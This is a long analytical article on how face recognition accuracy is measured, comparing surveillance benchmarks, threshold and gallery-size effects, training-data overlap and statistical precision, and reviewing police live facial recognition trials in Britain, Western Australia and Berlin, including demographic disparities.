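The competition counted each face in each image separately, even when the same person appeared in several images. A student who walks past appears in about ten images, and in practice one correct match may be enough. If those images were independent, a TPIR of 37% would give a 99% chance of at least one correct match. But a cap that hides the eyes in one image will usually hide them in the next, so the real chance is between 37% and 99%. False matches cluster in the same way. Thirty-six in an hour could come from 36 different strangers, or from four who each set off the alarm nine times.

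More than half of the marked faces in the test belong to people on the watchlist, a far higher share than on a normal street. At an FPIPI of 0.01, the best system made about 11,800 correct matches and 205 false ones, so almost all of its alerts were right. If the test had the same number of faces but only one in a thousand belonged to someone on the list, the same system at the same threshold would find about 21 of 57 watchlist faces. It would also make about 455 false matches, assuming that all false matches come from strangers, because there would be more strangers to mistake for people on the list. Only about 4% of its alerts would then be right.

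In other respects, the test may make the systems look worse than they are. At the strictest setting, the threshold allows only 21 false matches in the entire test. If just 21 of the 25,856 faces labelled as strangers actually belong to students on the watchlist, correct matches could be counted as false, use up that allowance and push the threshold far too high. In 2017, the organisers found thousands of such mislabelled faces. Kasım and colleagues still suspect errors among the unknown faces after the new clean-up, so labelling errors may explain part of the fall from 75% to 37% and then to 16%.

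Systems have clearly improved since 2017, when the best one found 2.5% of the enrolled faces at 100 false identifications. In 2024, the best found 37% at 205 false identifications, even though the organisers had tried to reduce matches from the same day. Cleaner labels must account for some of the gain, but the earlier results don't show how much. No later results on the 2024 version seem to have appeared, so the figures describe systems that are now more than two years old.

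### Thresholds that didn't carry over

Kasım and colleagues worked out the thresholds in the table from the test images, after seeing which faces belonged to strangers. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand, so they also chose thresholds on the 7,584-image validation set and applied them to the test set. Some systems still produced about the intended number of false matches, but others were far from that number, which changed their results considerably.

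The researchers don't give a cause for each system, but several features of the two sets make such shifts likely. At an FPIPI of 0.001, fewer than eight false matches in the validation set determine the threshold, so chance alone makes it unreliable. One stranger who resembles somebody on the watchlist could produce all of those matches within ten seconds while walking past.

The test images also contain more strangers' faces, with an average of 1.26 per image compared with 1.09 in the validation images. If a system is equally likely to mistake each stranger for a known person, this alone raises its FPIPI by about 15% at the same threshold.

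Some teams had also trained on the validation images. A system that has learned to reject those strangers will give them low scores, so a low threshold seems enough to keep strangers out, but new strangers in the test set may score higher. JointDetectID, a combined detector and recogniser trained partly on these images, did very well on the validation set and much worse on the test set. The validation probes also mostly came from the same sequence of images as the gallery pictures. Enrolled students therefore probably had higher match scores in validation than in the test, so a system could miss more of them than expected even if its threshold kept false matches at the intended level.

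### Judging whether the person is on the list at all

A good threshold depends on image quality, so researchers have looked for other signs that the person in a probe isn't enrolled. Bhatta and colleagues use the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs. For each probe, they searched a gallery of police-style portraits twice, once with that person's photographs included and once without. They then trained a small network to tell the two cases apart from the ranks of three more photographs of the top candidate.

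On portraits of African-American men, Bhatta and colleagues' method was right in 93% to 98% of cases, whether the probe was sharp, blurred, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels or distorted by simulated turbulence. A similarity threshold was right in only 71% to 72%, but they had set it to allow one false positive in 10,000, a limit their own method didn't have. They also trained a separate network for each kind of damage and each demographic group, so an operator would need to know what was wrong with the image before choosing a network.

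Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tried a rule that needs neither a threshold nor extra photographs. They searched with ten AdaFace networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If all ten ranked the same person first, the system accepted the match. A stranger has no true match in the gallery, so the networks are more likely to rank different lookalikes first.

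The table compares this rule with a threshold that the team set once on good portraits, and with the best threshold for each image quality, which an operator couldn't know in advance. The gallery has 12,926 people with two photographs each. Each cell shows the share of enrolled people accepted, then the share of strangers rejected.

| Probe | Fixed threshold | Best threshold in hindsight | All ten networks agree |
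|---|---|---|---|
| Good portrait | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 93.9% |
| Shrunk to 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 100% | 89.5% / 89.2% | 84.2% / 96.7% |
| Shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 100% | 64.4% / 65.1% | 33.0% / 98.4% |

The fixed threshold worked almost perfectly on good portraits but found almost nobody in the smallest images. It raised no false alarms there, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought the system was working well. The 99.8% also suggests the 71% in the study by Bhatta and colleagues reflects their very strict setting more than a general weakness of thresholds.

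Agreement among the networks was much more reliable on poor images than a fixed threshold was. When all ten agreed on an enrolled person in the smallest images, they named the right one at least 97% of the time. With the best threshold chosen in hindsight, only 66% to 84% of the enrolled people accepted were named correctly, depending on the gallery. But the two methods rejected different shares of strangers, and Pangelinan and colleagues don't report how many people a threshold would find if it let through as many strangers as the agreement rule does.

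The rule accepts too many strangers for use with a street camera. Six in a hundred strangers with good pictures would set off an alarm, and running ten networks on every face takes about ten times as much computing. A shorter watchlist makes false alarms more common, because with fewer lookalikes to choose from, the networks are more likely to pick the same one. With 2,500 people in the gallery, the rule accepted 8.3% of strangers with good pictures. The rule seems better suited to an investigator who has one poor image and wants to know whether the top candidate is worth pursuing. Evidence for that use is also limited, because the tests used artificially degraded portraits of Black men and included no misdetections.

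## Why accuracy figures from different benchmarks do not compare directly

In the 2024 Colorado challenge, the best system found 37% of watchlist faces at a threshold that produced 36 false matches an hour. Every published score depends on conditions like this threshold, and these conditions differ between benchmarks. The table gives the best results from the survey by Kim and colleagues, except for the TinyFace score, which comes from the 2026 system by Narayan and Patel.

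| Test | Best score | What the score counts | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFP-FP, frontal and profile web photographs | 99.32% | Pairs of photographs correctly judged "same" or "different" | 50% |
| IJB-C, web photographs and videos | 97.99% | Same-person comparisons accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01% | 0.01% |
| TinyFace, small web faces | 76.2% | Probes with the right person in first place (rank-1 accuracy) | almost 0% |
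| IJB-S, surveillance videos | 73.04% | The same, with 202 people in the gallery | 0.5% |
| NIST, border photographs against visa photographs | 99.87% | Searches that find the right person among 12.4 million (a miss rate of 0.13%) | almost 0% |

The score is 26 points lower on IJB-S than on CFP-FP. The two benchmarks differ in the measure used, the size of the gallery and the number of pictures per person, as well as in image quality, so the drop can't be attributed to poor images alone.

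### Pair accuracy, acceptance rate and rank-1 accuracy

Pair accuracy combines false matches and false non-matches in one number. If both errors are equally common on CFP-FP, an accuracy of 99.32% means a false match rate (FMR) of 0.68%, which is 68 times the 0.01% FMR used for the IJB-C score. In a search against a list of 202 people, an FMR of 0.68% would raise a false alarm for about three-quarters of strangers, and an FMR of 0.01% for about 2%. The one-point gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much harder the IJB-C images are.

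Changing the permitted FMR also changes the score of a single network. In *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026), a new network accepts 97.65% of same-person comparisons on IJB-C at an FMR of 0.1%, 96.58% at 0.01% and 94.83% at 0.001%. (The paper calls this state of the art, although the survey lists more than twenty better results at 0.01%.)

Rank-1 accuracy involves no threshold, so it can't be converted into pair accuracy or into the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at a given false positive identification rate (FPIR). On the surveillance faces of Cheng and colleagues, for example, CentreFace scored 88.0% for pair accuracy, 29.9% for rank-1 accuracy and 3.1% for TPIR at an FPIR of 1%. *IARPA Janus Benchmark* (2018), the paper that introduced IJB-C, warned that single-image verification and closed-set tests don't adequately reflect how people use face recognition systems.

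The top scores in the table also belong to different systems, but that accounts for little of the gap between benchmarks. One version of KP-RPE, which appears in all four of the survey's benchmark tables, scores 99.01% on CFP-FP, 97.13% on IJB-C, 75.80% on TinyFace and 72.78% on IJB-S.

A fairer comparison keeps both the network and the measure the same. Gong, Shi and Jain (2019), in *Video Face Recognition*, tested C-FAN on the web images of IJB-A and the surveillance footage of IJB-S. Its rank-1 accuracy was 94.6% on IJB-A and 53.0% on IJB-S with several enrolment photographs per person. Its TPIR at an FPIR of 1% was 86.9% on IJB-A and 27.4% on IJB-S. The surveillance footage is much harder by both measures, but the loss is 41.6 points in rank-1 accuracy and 59.5 points in TPIR.

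### Five tests within IJB-S

*IJB-S* (Kalka, Maze and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark with more than 30 hours of surveillance video from a US defence site and over 15 million hand-marked faces. Its five identification tests all use the same 202 people but differ in what the gallery and the probes contain. The table shows C-FAN's results.

| Test | Gallery | Probe | Rank-1 | TPIR at FPIR 1% |
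|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance-to-still | One frontal photograph per person | Surveillance video | 50.8% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance-to-booking | Several photographs from different angles | Surveillance video | 53.0% | 27.4% |
| Multi-view surveillance-to-booking | Several photographs | Several videos combined | 96.0% | 70.8% |
| Surveillance-to-surveillance | Surveillance video | Surveillance video | 10.1% | 0.1% |
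| Drone surveillance-to-booking | Several photographs | Video from a small fixed-wing drone | 7.6% | 0.0% |

"C-FAN's rank-1 accuracy on IJB-S" could therefore refer to a score anywhere from 8% to 96%, depending on the test. The survey's 73.04% for C-FAN is for surveillance-to-still. DaliFace's 72.2%, from Robbins and colleagues, is for surveillance-to-booking with seven photographs per person, so the two systems can't be ranked by these scores.

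Combining videos had the largest effect. The multi-view percentages are consistent with a test that used one probe for each of the 202 people, with C-FAN identifying 194 correctly. A system that can collect footage of someone from several cameras has a much easier task than one that has only a single clip. By contrast, *FunFace* (2026) scores the DroneSURF drone videos frame by frame. A system that recognises someone in one frame out of ten gets 10% under that rule, whereas NIST's video test would count the person as found.

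Better enrolment photographs raised rank-1 accuracy by only two points but TPIR by eleven. *Additional Baseline Metrics for the paper "Extended YouTube Faces"* (2019) reports a similar effect on web videos, where one network's TPIR at an FPIR of 1% rose from 20% with a single gallery image per person to 45% with all available images. When the gallery consists of surveillance video, accuracy falls drastically. Gong and colleagues noticed that C-FAN then tended to pick gallery entries with good picture quality, even when the right person's entry was blurrier.

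### Faces that the detector misses

The 0.0% in the drone test results partly from the scoring. The detector found no face in 29 of the 79 probes, and Gong and colleagues represented each by a list of zeros. They explain that the FPIR therefore couldn't fall below 36.71% (29 out of 79). Under NIST's rules, a stranger whose face the software can't find never causes a false alarm, so the same footage could have produced a different TPIR.

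Missed faces are common in the rest of IJB-S too. Gong and colleagues detected about 9 million of 16 million faces, and Robbins and colleagues detected 7.28 million of 15 million. Each person appears in many frames, so these figures don't mean that half the people were missed. The original scoring rules account for the detection rate, but Gong and colleagues left it out because they were studying recognition.

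Zheng, Ranjan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automatic System for Unconstrained Video-Based Face Recognition*, scored one system in two ways on the surveillance-to-still test. They first discarded every track (a run of frames showing one person) that was shorter than 25 frames or had a low average detector confidence. Rank-1 accuracy on the remaining tracks was 69.8%. When they kept all tracks and used the end-to-end measure of Kalka and colleagues, the rank-1 score was 32.4%. Accepting the right person anywhere in the top 50 raised the result to 94.3% on the filtered tracks but only 47.6% on the end-to-end measure, so roughly half of the faces in the end-to-end test had probably been lost before the search.

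Scores can also depend on whether a system uses the benchmark's annotations. Some researchers use the hand-drawn boxes to decide which detected faces belong to the same person. Zheng and colleagues, who let their software decide, consider a direct comparison between the two approaches "not meaningful". *End-to-End Protocols and Performance Metrics For Unconstrained Face Recognition* argues for end-to-end tests because testing each stage separately misses errors that one stage passes on to the next. The survey's table for IJB-S gives only rank-1 and rank-5 accuracy, with no detection rates.

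### What a larger gallery does

Kim and colleagues repeated the surveillance-to-still test after adding people from another dataset to the gallery. The probes stayed the same.

| People in the gallery | Rank-1 | Right person in top five | TPIR at FPIR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 68.2% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 61.6% | 43.7% |
| 5,202 | 51.1% | 57.3% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 55.1% | 38.0% |

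Rank-1 accuracy can't rise in an experiment that only adds people to the gallery. The right person's score against the probe stays the same, and each added person either scores lower and changes nothing, or scores higher and ranks above them. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes the same mechanism in earlier research, where larger galleries raised wrong candidates' scores but left the right person's scores largely unchanged.

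The size of the loss depends on the probe. Suppose a random stranger has a chance q of scoring higher than the right person. If the comparisons are independent, the right person comes first among N people with a probability of

(1 − q)^(N − 1)

For a sharp probe, the chance q that a given wrong person outscores the right one might be one in a million. The right person then ranks first 99.98% of the time among 202 people and 99.0% of the time among 10,202. For a blurred probe, the same increase in gallery size lowers that rate from 98% to 36% if q is one in 10,000, and from 82% to almost zero if q is one in 1,000. Accuracy on mediocre images can therefore look nearly as high as accuracy on sharp ones when the gallery is small. This is also why NIST can report a miss rate of 0.13% among 12.4 million people, since visa and border photographs are mostly of good quality.

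Accuracy tends to fall gradually as the gallery grows when the probes have many different values of q. In the survey's experiment, rank-1 accuracy fell by about eight points for each tenfold increase in gallery size. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) also found a straight-line relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of gallery size. In that study, rank-1 accuracy on artificial biometric data fell from 58% with 1,000 people to below 15% with 64,000.

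TinyFace and IJB-S have similar scores in the first table, 76% and 73%, for searches of very different sizes. A TinyFace search covers nearly 158,000 gallery images, and an IJB-S search covers 202 people. If accuracy kept falling eight points with each tenfold increase in gallery size, the IJB-S score would be about 50% with a gallery as large as TinyFace's. This estimate is rough, because nobody has shown that the rate stays constant up to that size.

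TPIR fell by 8 points and rank-1 accuracy by 14. TPIR counts only high-scoring matches, which an added person is probably less likely to outscore. Keeping the FPIR at 1% required a higher threshold, which can only lower the TPIR. If an operator kept the same threshold while the watchlist grew from 202 to 10,202 people, the FPIR would rise from 1% to roughly 40%, assuming independent comparisons.

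The experiment may understate the loss. The added photographs come from another dataset, and the network may reject them more easily because they look different from the IJB-S photographs. The survey also doesn't name the network, whose starting score of 62.0% is 11 points below the best result the survey lists for the same test.

### Test subjects in the training data

Web benchmarks and training sets both contain many celebrities, so a network may be tested on people it was trained on. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that 46.93% of the people they checked in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) also appear in MS1MV2, a widely used training set. They trained networks by six methods, with and without these people. Including them, with cleaned-up labels, raised average accuracy on LFW and two harder versions of it by only 0.01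 to 0.13 percentage points. However, the six methods' average scores over five test sets differed by only 0.17 points from best to worst when all were trained on the full set under the same conditions. An overlap that affects one system more than another could therefore change their ranking.

The effect can be much larger at a strict FMR. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) searched WebFace42M, the training set behind the best IJB-C score, for people who also appear in IJB-C. They used a network trained on other data and checked a sample of the matches by eye. They estimate that 9.9% of the people in IJB-C are also in WebFace42M, even though WebFace42M's makers said they had removed the overlap.

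To measure the consequences, they used MS1MV3, another web collection, to test a network trained on WebFace42M. They flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M. The table shows the share of same-person comparisons that the network wrongly rejected, before and after they removed those people and merged duplicates.

| FMR | Everyone in the test | Overlapping people removed |
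|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 1.65% |
| 0.001% | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 0.0001% | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Training pushes apart the embeddings of people in the training set. If the same people appear in the benchmark, fewer pairs of different people get high scores, so a lower threshold is enough to reach the target false match rate (FMR). Removing the overlapping people raised the threshold for an FMR of one in a million from 0.34 to 0.53, and many more same-person comparisons fell below it.

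Removing the same number of people at random had almost no effect, so the smaller test set isn't the cause. But the people missing from WebFace42M may still be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as worse photographs. The overlap in IJB-C was far smaller, at 9.9%, so its scores are probably much less inflated.

This problem should affect surveillance benchmarks less because most of their subjects are not celebrities. Among sets of masked faces, Dai and colleagues flagged 49% and 60% of the people in two sets of Chinese celebrities from the web, but at most 0.3% in three sets whose makers took the photographs themselves. Some of the gap between IJB-C and IJB-S may therefore come from inflated scores on IJB-C's web images.

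Training data also affects accuracy when it does not overlap with the test data. In the survey, AdaFace scores 65.3% on IJB-S after training on MS1MV2 and 71.4% after training on WebFace12M, using the same type of network. On CFP-FP, the same change in training data adds less than one percentage point.

### How precise is 73%?

A benchmark tests a sample of people, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If each of the 202 people in IJB-S counts as one independent trial, the standard error of an accuracy of 73% is

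√(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 202) ≈ 0.031

or about three percentage points. A 95% interval extends about six points either way, from 67% to 79%. Of the 16 results that the survey lists for IJB-S, 11 fall inside it.

IJB-S has many clips of most people, but clips of the same person aren't independent trials. With m clips per person and a correlation ρ between the results of one person's clips, n people are worth

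n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. Ten clips each and a correlation of 0.5 would make 202 people worth 367 trials and reduce the standard error to 2.3 points. In practice, researchers can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 202 people at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score from all of their clips. Neither method covers the uncertainty about other sites and cameras, which is probably larger.

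Similar limits apply to false matches. Dai and colleagues calculated that IJB-C's 15.6 million different-person comparisons are equivalent to only 1.2 million independent ones at an FMR of 0.01%. These would produce about 120 independent false matches, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. At an FMR of one in a million, the comparisons are equivalent to 2.7 million independent ones, which would produce fewer than three false matches. A common rule requires at least 30, and a looser one requires ten. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) shows that confidence intervals that handle repeated photographs badly can make one of two equally good algorithms look worse.

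Comparing two systems on the same clips is more precise than testing them on different people, because a person who is hard for one system to recognise is usually hard for the other. Only the people on whom the systems disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, in a test of 202 people, a new system recognises six people that the old one misses, and misses four that the old one recognises. Its accuracy is then one percentage point higher, and the standard error of this difference is about 1.6 points. If the systems had been tested on separate groups of 202 people, the standard error would be 4.4 points.

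A one-point gain on IJB-S is too small to be convincing. It amounts to a net gain of two people, which could mean, for example, that the new system identified six people the old one missed and missed four the old one identified. If both systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times out of four. Even a new system that lost nobody would have to gain six people, or three points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. TinyFace is larger, but accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 0.7 points if all 3,728 probes are independent. The best three systems there, including the one by Dilaver and Riggan, are within half a point of one another.

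Readers usually can't make a paired comparison themselves, because papers seldom publish the result for each probe. Tu and colleagues at least give intervals for their gains in recognising people by face and body together. Their weighting of frames raised rank-1 accuracy by 2.9 points on one dataset, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.1. On the other dataset, they describe the change as "not statistically resolved".

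### What a surveillance result must state

- The task and the measure, and whether a score counts frames, clips or people.
- The number of people in the gallery, and the number and quality of their photographs.
- The TPIR and the FPIR at the same threshold, the number of false alarms per hour, and whether the developers chose the threshold before seeing the test data.
- The number of enrolled people and strangers who were filmed, and how the researchers checked their identities.
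- The share of people and clips in which the software found no usable face, and how the score counts them.
- The camera, distance, face size in pixels, light and weather, and the time between the gallery photograph and the probe.
- The training data, and any people who appear in both training and test.
- A confidence interval calculated by resampling people, and paired results for any claimed improvement.

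## Trials with police cameras on real streets

Police forces that use face recognition on real streets report a few false alerts a year, far fewer than the 36 an hour at one setting in the 2024 Colorado test. Better software probably explains part of the difference, but police also choose the camera position, lens and watchlist to suit the software. Their figures also exclude wanted people the system failed to detect.

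### How a live system differs from a distant camera

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a video feed with a watchlist within seconds. Police usually mount the cameras on or near a marked van and aim them at a short stretch of pavement, called the "zone of recognition", where most faces should be large, sharp and turned towards the lens.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test of NEC's NeoFace software by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. In its final settings, the software ignored faces with fewer than 60 pixels between the eyes in London, or 40 in Cardiff. An adult's eyes are about 63 mm apart, so 60 pixels between them is roughly one pixel per millimetre. At that resolution, a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers only 2 m of pavement. The camera therefore has to face a narrow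 passage or share the width of the street with a second camera, as it did in most of NPL's test.

Someone who takes 3.6 seconds to walk through a 5 m zone appears in about 90 frames at 25 frames a second. One good frame can be enough for a match, but the software may have to skip some frames or faces when the street is busy.

The watchlist is short and consists mainly of police portraits. Essex Police list 16 deployments, with watchlists of 1,872 to 2,645 images. The small size helps keep false alerts rare, because they increase with watchlist size. An officer looks at each alert before anyone approaches the person.

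### What police records count

Essex Police define the true recognition rate, also called the true positive identification rate (TPIR), as the number of correct alerts divided by the number of times that people on the watchlist passed the camera. Nobody knows the second number on an ordinary day, because there is no record of wanted people who walk past without setting off an alert.

The Western Australian trial of 2026 is a good example. According to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, officers deployed the system 100 times at 43 locations between June and October. It scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. Those nine false alerts give two very different rates:

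- Per face scanned: 9 ÷ 1,380,882 = 0.00065%, or 1 in 153,000
- Per alert: 9 ÷ 292 = 3.1%, or 1 in 32

The police published only the first rate, which measures the risk to a passer-by, and not the second, which an officer could use to judge how far to trust an alert.

Neither rate depends on how many watchlisted people the system missed. The published figures would be the same whether it made its 283 correct alerts while missing about 35 of the watchlisted people who walked past (catching 89%) or about 283 (catching half).

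The share of wrong alerts also depends on who walks past. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces but raised only 15 alerts. If false alerts were as common per face there as in the whole trial, about 1.5 of those 15, or 10%, would have been wrong.

The table compares this trial with the British figures. The Essex totals come from Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026). For London, the number of false alerts comes from BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the number of people scanned from the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025), and the share of alerts that were false from the South East Londoner.

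| Police force | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| Essex, first 76 deployments from August 2024 | 2,586,230 | 4 | 1 in 647,000 | 1.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024–September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.56% (2025) |

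Essex Police's website gives a total of 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments, or about 1,400 per deployment. But the 16 deployments listed on the site average more than 17,000 faces each, so the larger total is almost certainly right.

In London, 87.5% of police face recognition alerts in 2020 were false. Better software can lower this share, but so can a watchlist that includes more people who walk past the camera.

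Small trials give less certain estimates of how often a system wrongly flags people. In eight deployments at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, the Home Office counted about 7,500 faces and no incorrect alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 2,500 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no incorrect alerts among that many faces.

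None of these figures is broken down by weather or light. Western Australia also published no figures by demographic group, although an internal evaluation is to follow.

### Volunteers at a Berlin station

Researchers measure misses by putting volunteers on a watchlist, sending them past the camera and counting how often the system raises the right alert. The German government began such a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017, using surveillance cameras and three recognition systems.

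kleineAnfragen's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* contains results of the face recognition pilot at Berlin Südkreuz station, as quoted by members of the German parliament. In the first phase, with 312 volunteers, the three systems combined had a hit rate of 76.7% and a false match rate of 0.67%. Individual systems had an average hit rate of 68.5%. The final report nevertheless called two of the three systems suitable for police use and leaned towards combining them.

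If 0.67% is the share of passers-by who set off a false alert, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would produce 670 false alerts daily, too many for a small team to check. That rate would be about 1,000 times the rate per face in Western Australia. The quoted results don't separate day from night or distinguish demographic groups. EUCPN's *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool* reports that lighting and quick movement had a considerable effect in an earlier German police trial.

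### London and Cardiff, 2022

NPL ran a larger test in July and August 2022. It sent 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies with some police cadets, through the crowds at five police deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, which gave about 4,000 known passes.

The volunteers weren't on the live watchlist, because alerts for them would have disrupted the police operation. NPL later compared the recorded video with the volunteers' portraits and about 178,000 police photographs. To measure false alerts, it removed the portraits and counted how often the software matched a volunteer to somebody else.

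| Match threshold | Volunteers' passes recognised (TPIR) | False alerts with 178,000 images (FPIR) | Estimate for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | below 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Accepting lower-quality face images at the detection stage raised the rate of correct matches by four percentage points and increased false alerts from 10 to 12. Lowering the threshold to 0.58 raised the rate slightly less and nearly doubled the false alerts. These counts are small, so the advantage of accepting lower-quality images could partly be luck.

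The headline result of 89% is higher than the 72% from earlier Metropolitan Police trials, which had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1 in 1,000 with smaller watchlists. But NPL chose the looser settings after seeing results on the same footage. Police can also adjust their settings on the day, but they have to do so without a record of the faces the system missed.

Other features of the test made recognition easier. NPL took the portraits within a day or two of the walks, whereas a police photograph may be years old. It also told volunteers not to look down at their phones, but a wanted person who sees a marked van can turn away or take another street. However, compressing the recorded video may have lowered the score.

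The same software did much better on still photographs of the same volunteers. It ranked the right person first in every one of about 4,000 searches, and only 13 of the correct matches scored below 0.653. At a threshold of 0.60, it would therefore have missed at most 0.3% of the photographs, compared with 11% of the passes on video. Testing it only on good photographs would have greatly underestimated how often it missed people on the street.

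### Crowds, sun and heat

The system recognised 91% of passes when no more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when it was busier, probably because other people hid the shorter volunteers. On the most crowded day, the rate was 77% for volunteers under 170 cm and 91% for taller ones. Raising the camera would give it a clearer view over the people in front, but it would film faces from a steeper angle.

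All five days were bright and sunny, so the test can't show the effect of rain, snow or darkness. Sun caused some trouble even in the phone photographs, which staff retook if they were out of focus or blurred. For five of the roughly 1,140 phone photographs, the correct match scored lower than the highest-scoring wrong match across all the photographs. Reflections in glasses obscured the face in four, and the sun left dark shadows in the eye sockets in the fifth.

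In Cardiff, the cameras failed in heat that reached 33 °C, and the police quickly set up a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces were smaller and less frontal in the replacement's images, and the recognition rate dropped significantly until NPL relaxed the detection settings. Camera setup can evidently reduce a live system's accuracy within an afternoon.

### One program, two very different results

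The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later tested another company's software on the same recordings. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a TPIR of 89.3% at a threshold of 55, the setting that Essex Police use. The FPIR was 0.17% with 180,000 images. NPL scales this down to 1 in 5,700 for 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for 1,800.

The NEC and Corsight software had almost identical overall hit rates, but their lower rates came on different days. NEC recognised 90% of passes on 7 July and 89% on 28 July, while Corsight recognised 84% and 93%, so a site that suits one product may not suit another.

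University of Cambridge researchers tested Corsight's software on the street in Essex. During live deployments in Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past police vans, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. With the threshold set at 55, the system identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

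The same company's software, at the same threshold, missed about 10% of people in one test and about 50% in the other. The cameras, light, crowds, portraits and software version may all have differed. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that environmental conditions affected recognition in both studies, but doesn't explain the difference in results. The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) suggested that the force bring the two research teams together to find out why.

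For a watchlist of about 2,000 images, NPL's results imply roughly one false alert per 53,000 faces, or about 49 in the 2.6 million faces that Essex Police scanned, but the force recorded four. The difference could arise if the cameras in Essex deliver poorer face images than those in NPL's recordings. Poorer images would lower match scores for everyone, so a fixed threshold would produce fewer false alerts and more misses. Artificially degraded portraits had the same effect in the tests by Pangelinan and colleagues.

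This explanation is uncertain, because NPL's rate is based on seven false alerts involving only three volunteers, none of them white. Essex may also have a different mix of passers-by, and its count of faces may include the same person several times. If the explanation is correct, though, a low number of false alerts can mean that a system recognises too few people.

### Differences between demographic groups

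NEC's software recognised Black women least often, at 83%, compared with 89% for all volunteers. Corsight's recognised Black men most often, at 94%, and white men least often, at 86%. NPL found neither pattern statistically significant, but the Cambridge team found that Corsight's software was significantly more likely to identify Black participants, and also more likely to identify men than women.

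When the threshold was low enough to produce many false alerts, both products disproportionately mismatched Black people. With the list of 180,000 images and a threshold of 45, Corsight's software wrongly matched Black women in 5.0% of passes and white women in none. NPL calls the software "equitable" at 55, partly because the difference in false alerts isn't statistically significant. But NPL also says there were too few false alerts at that threshold to reveal a difference.

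Police operations show a similar imbalance. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black. Even if 40% of the people who walked past were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about once in 80 times. The software may not be the only cause, because a stranger is more likely to resemble someone on the list if it contains many people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

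### The officer who checks the alert

After an alert, an officer compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decides whether to approach the person. In London, officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the system had falsely flagged. This check prevented some unnecessary stops, but it can't help find a wanted person whom the system did not flag.

Comparing the two faces in an alert is also difficult for officers. People make far more mistakes than algorithms on the same kinds of face-matching tasks, according to Policing Insight, and a false alert usually shows the officer two people who look alike. Speaking to the person doesn't always settle the matter quickly. The South East Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents.

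The check also affects the statistics. Essex Police distinguish a "true alert", where the two images show the same person, from a "confirmed true alert", where officers have spoken to the person and established who it is. The 16 deployments on the force's website produced 145 alerts, all counted as correct, but only 118 interventions. The force presumably judged the other 27 alerts from the images alone, so a convincing lookalike could have been counted as a correct match.

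### What police and critics conclude

Police in Western Australia take their nine false alerts as evidence of "a high level of system accuracy". In Britain, the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* concludes from NPL's 2023 report that police can choose settings that produce no statistically significant demographic differences. Big Brother Watch (2023) says the same report confirms that the technology has significant race and sex biases, which the police say they can reduce.

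Big Brother Watch also said that wrongly flagging one person in 6,000 was "nothing to boast about", according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. On the busiest test day, when about 38,000 people walked past, that rate would have produced six false alerts. The newer official counts are much lower, so police systems probably now flag the wrong person less often than that estimate suggests.

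Critics have a stronger case when they point to missing evidence. Electronic Frontiers Australia argues that error rates in police use remain uncertain because forces publish so little audited data from live trials. Western Australia's police cite NPL's tests to support their system's accuracy, but a hit rate from London and Cardiff doesn't measure how many people the force's own cameras missed in Perth.

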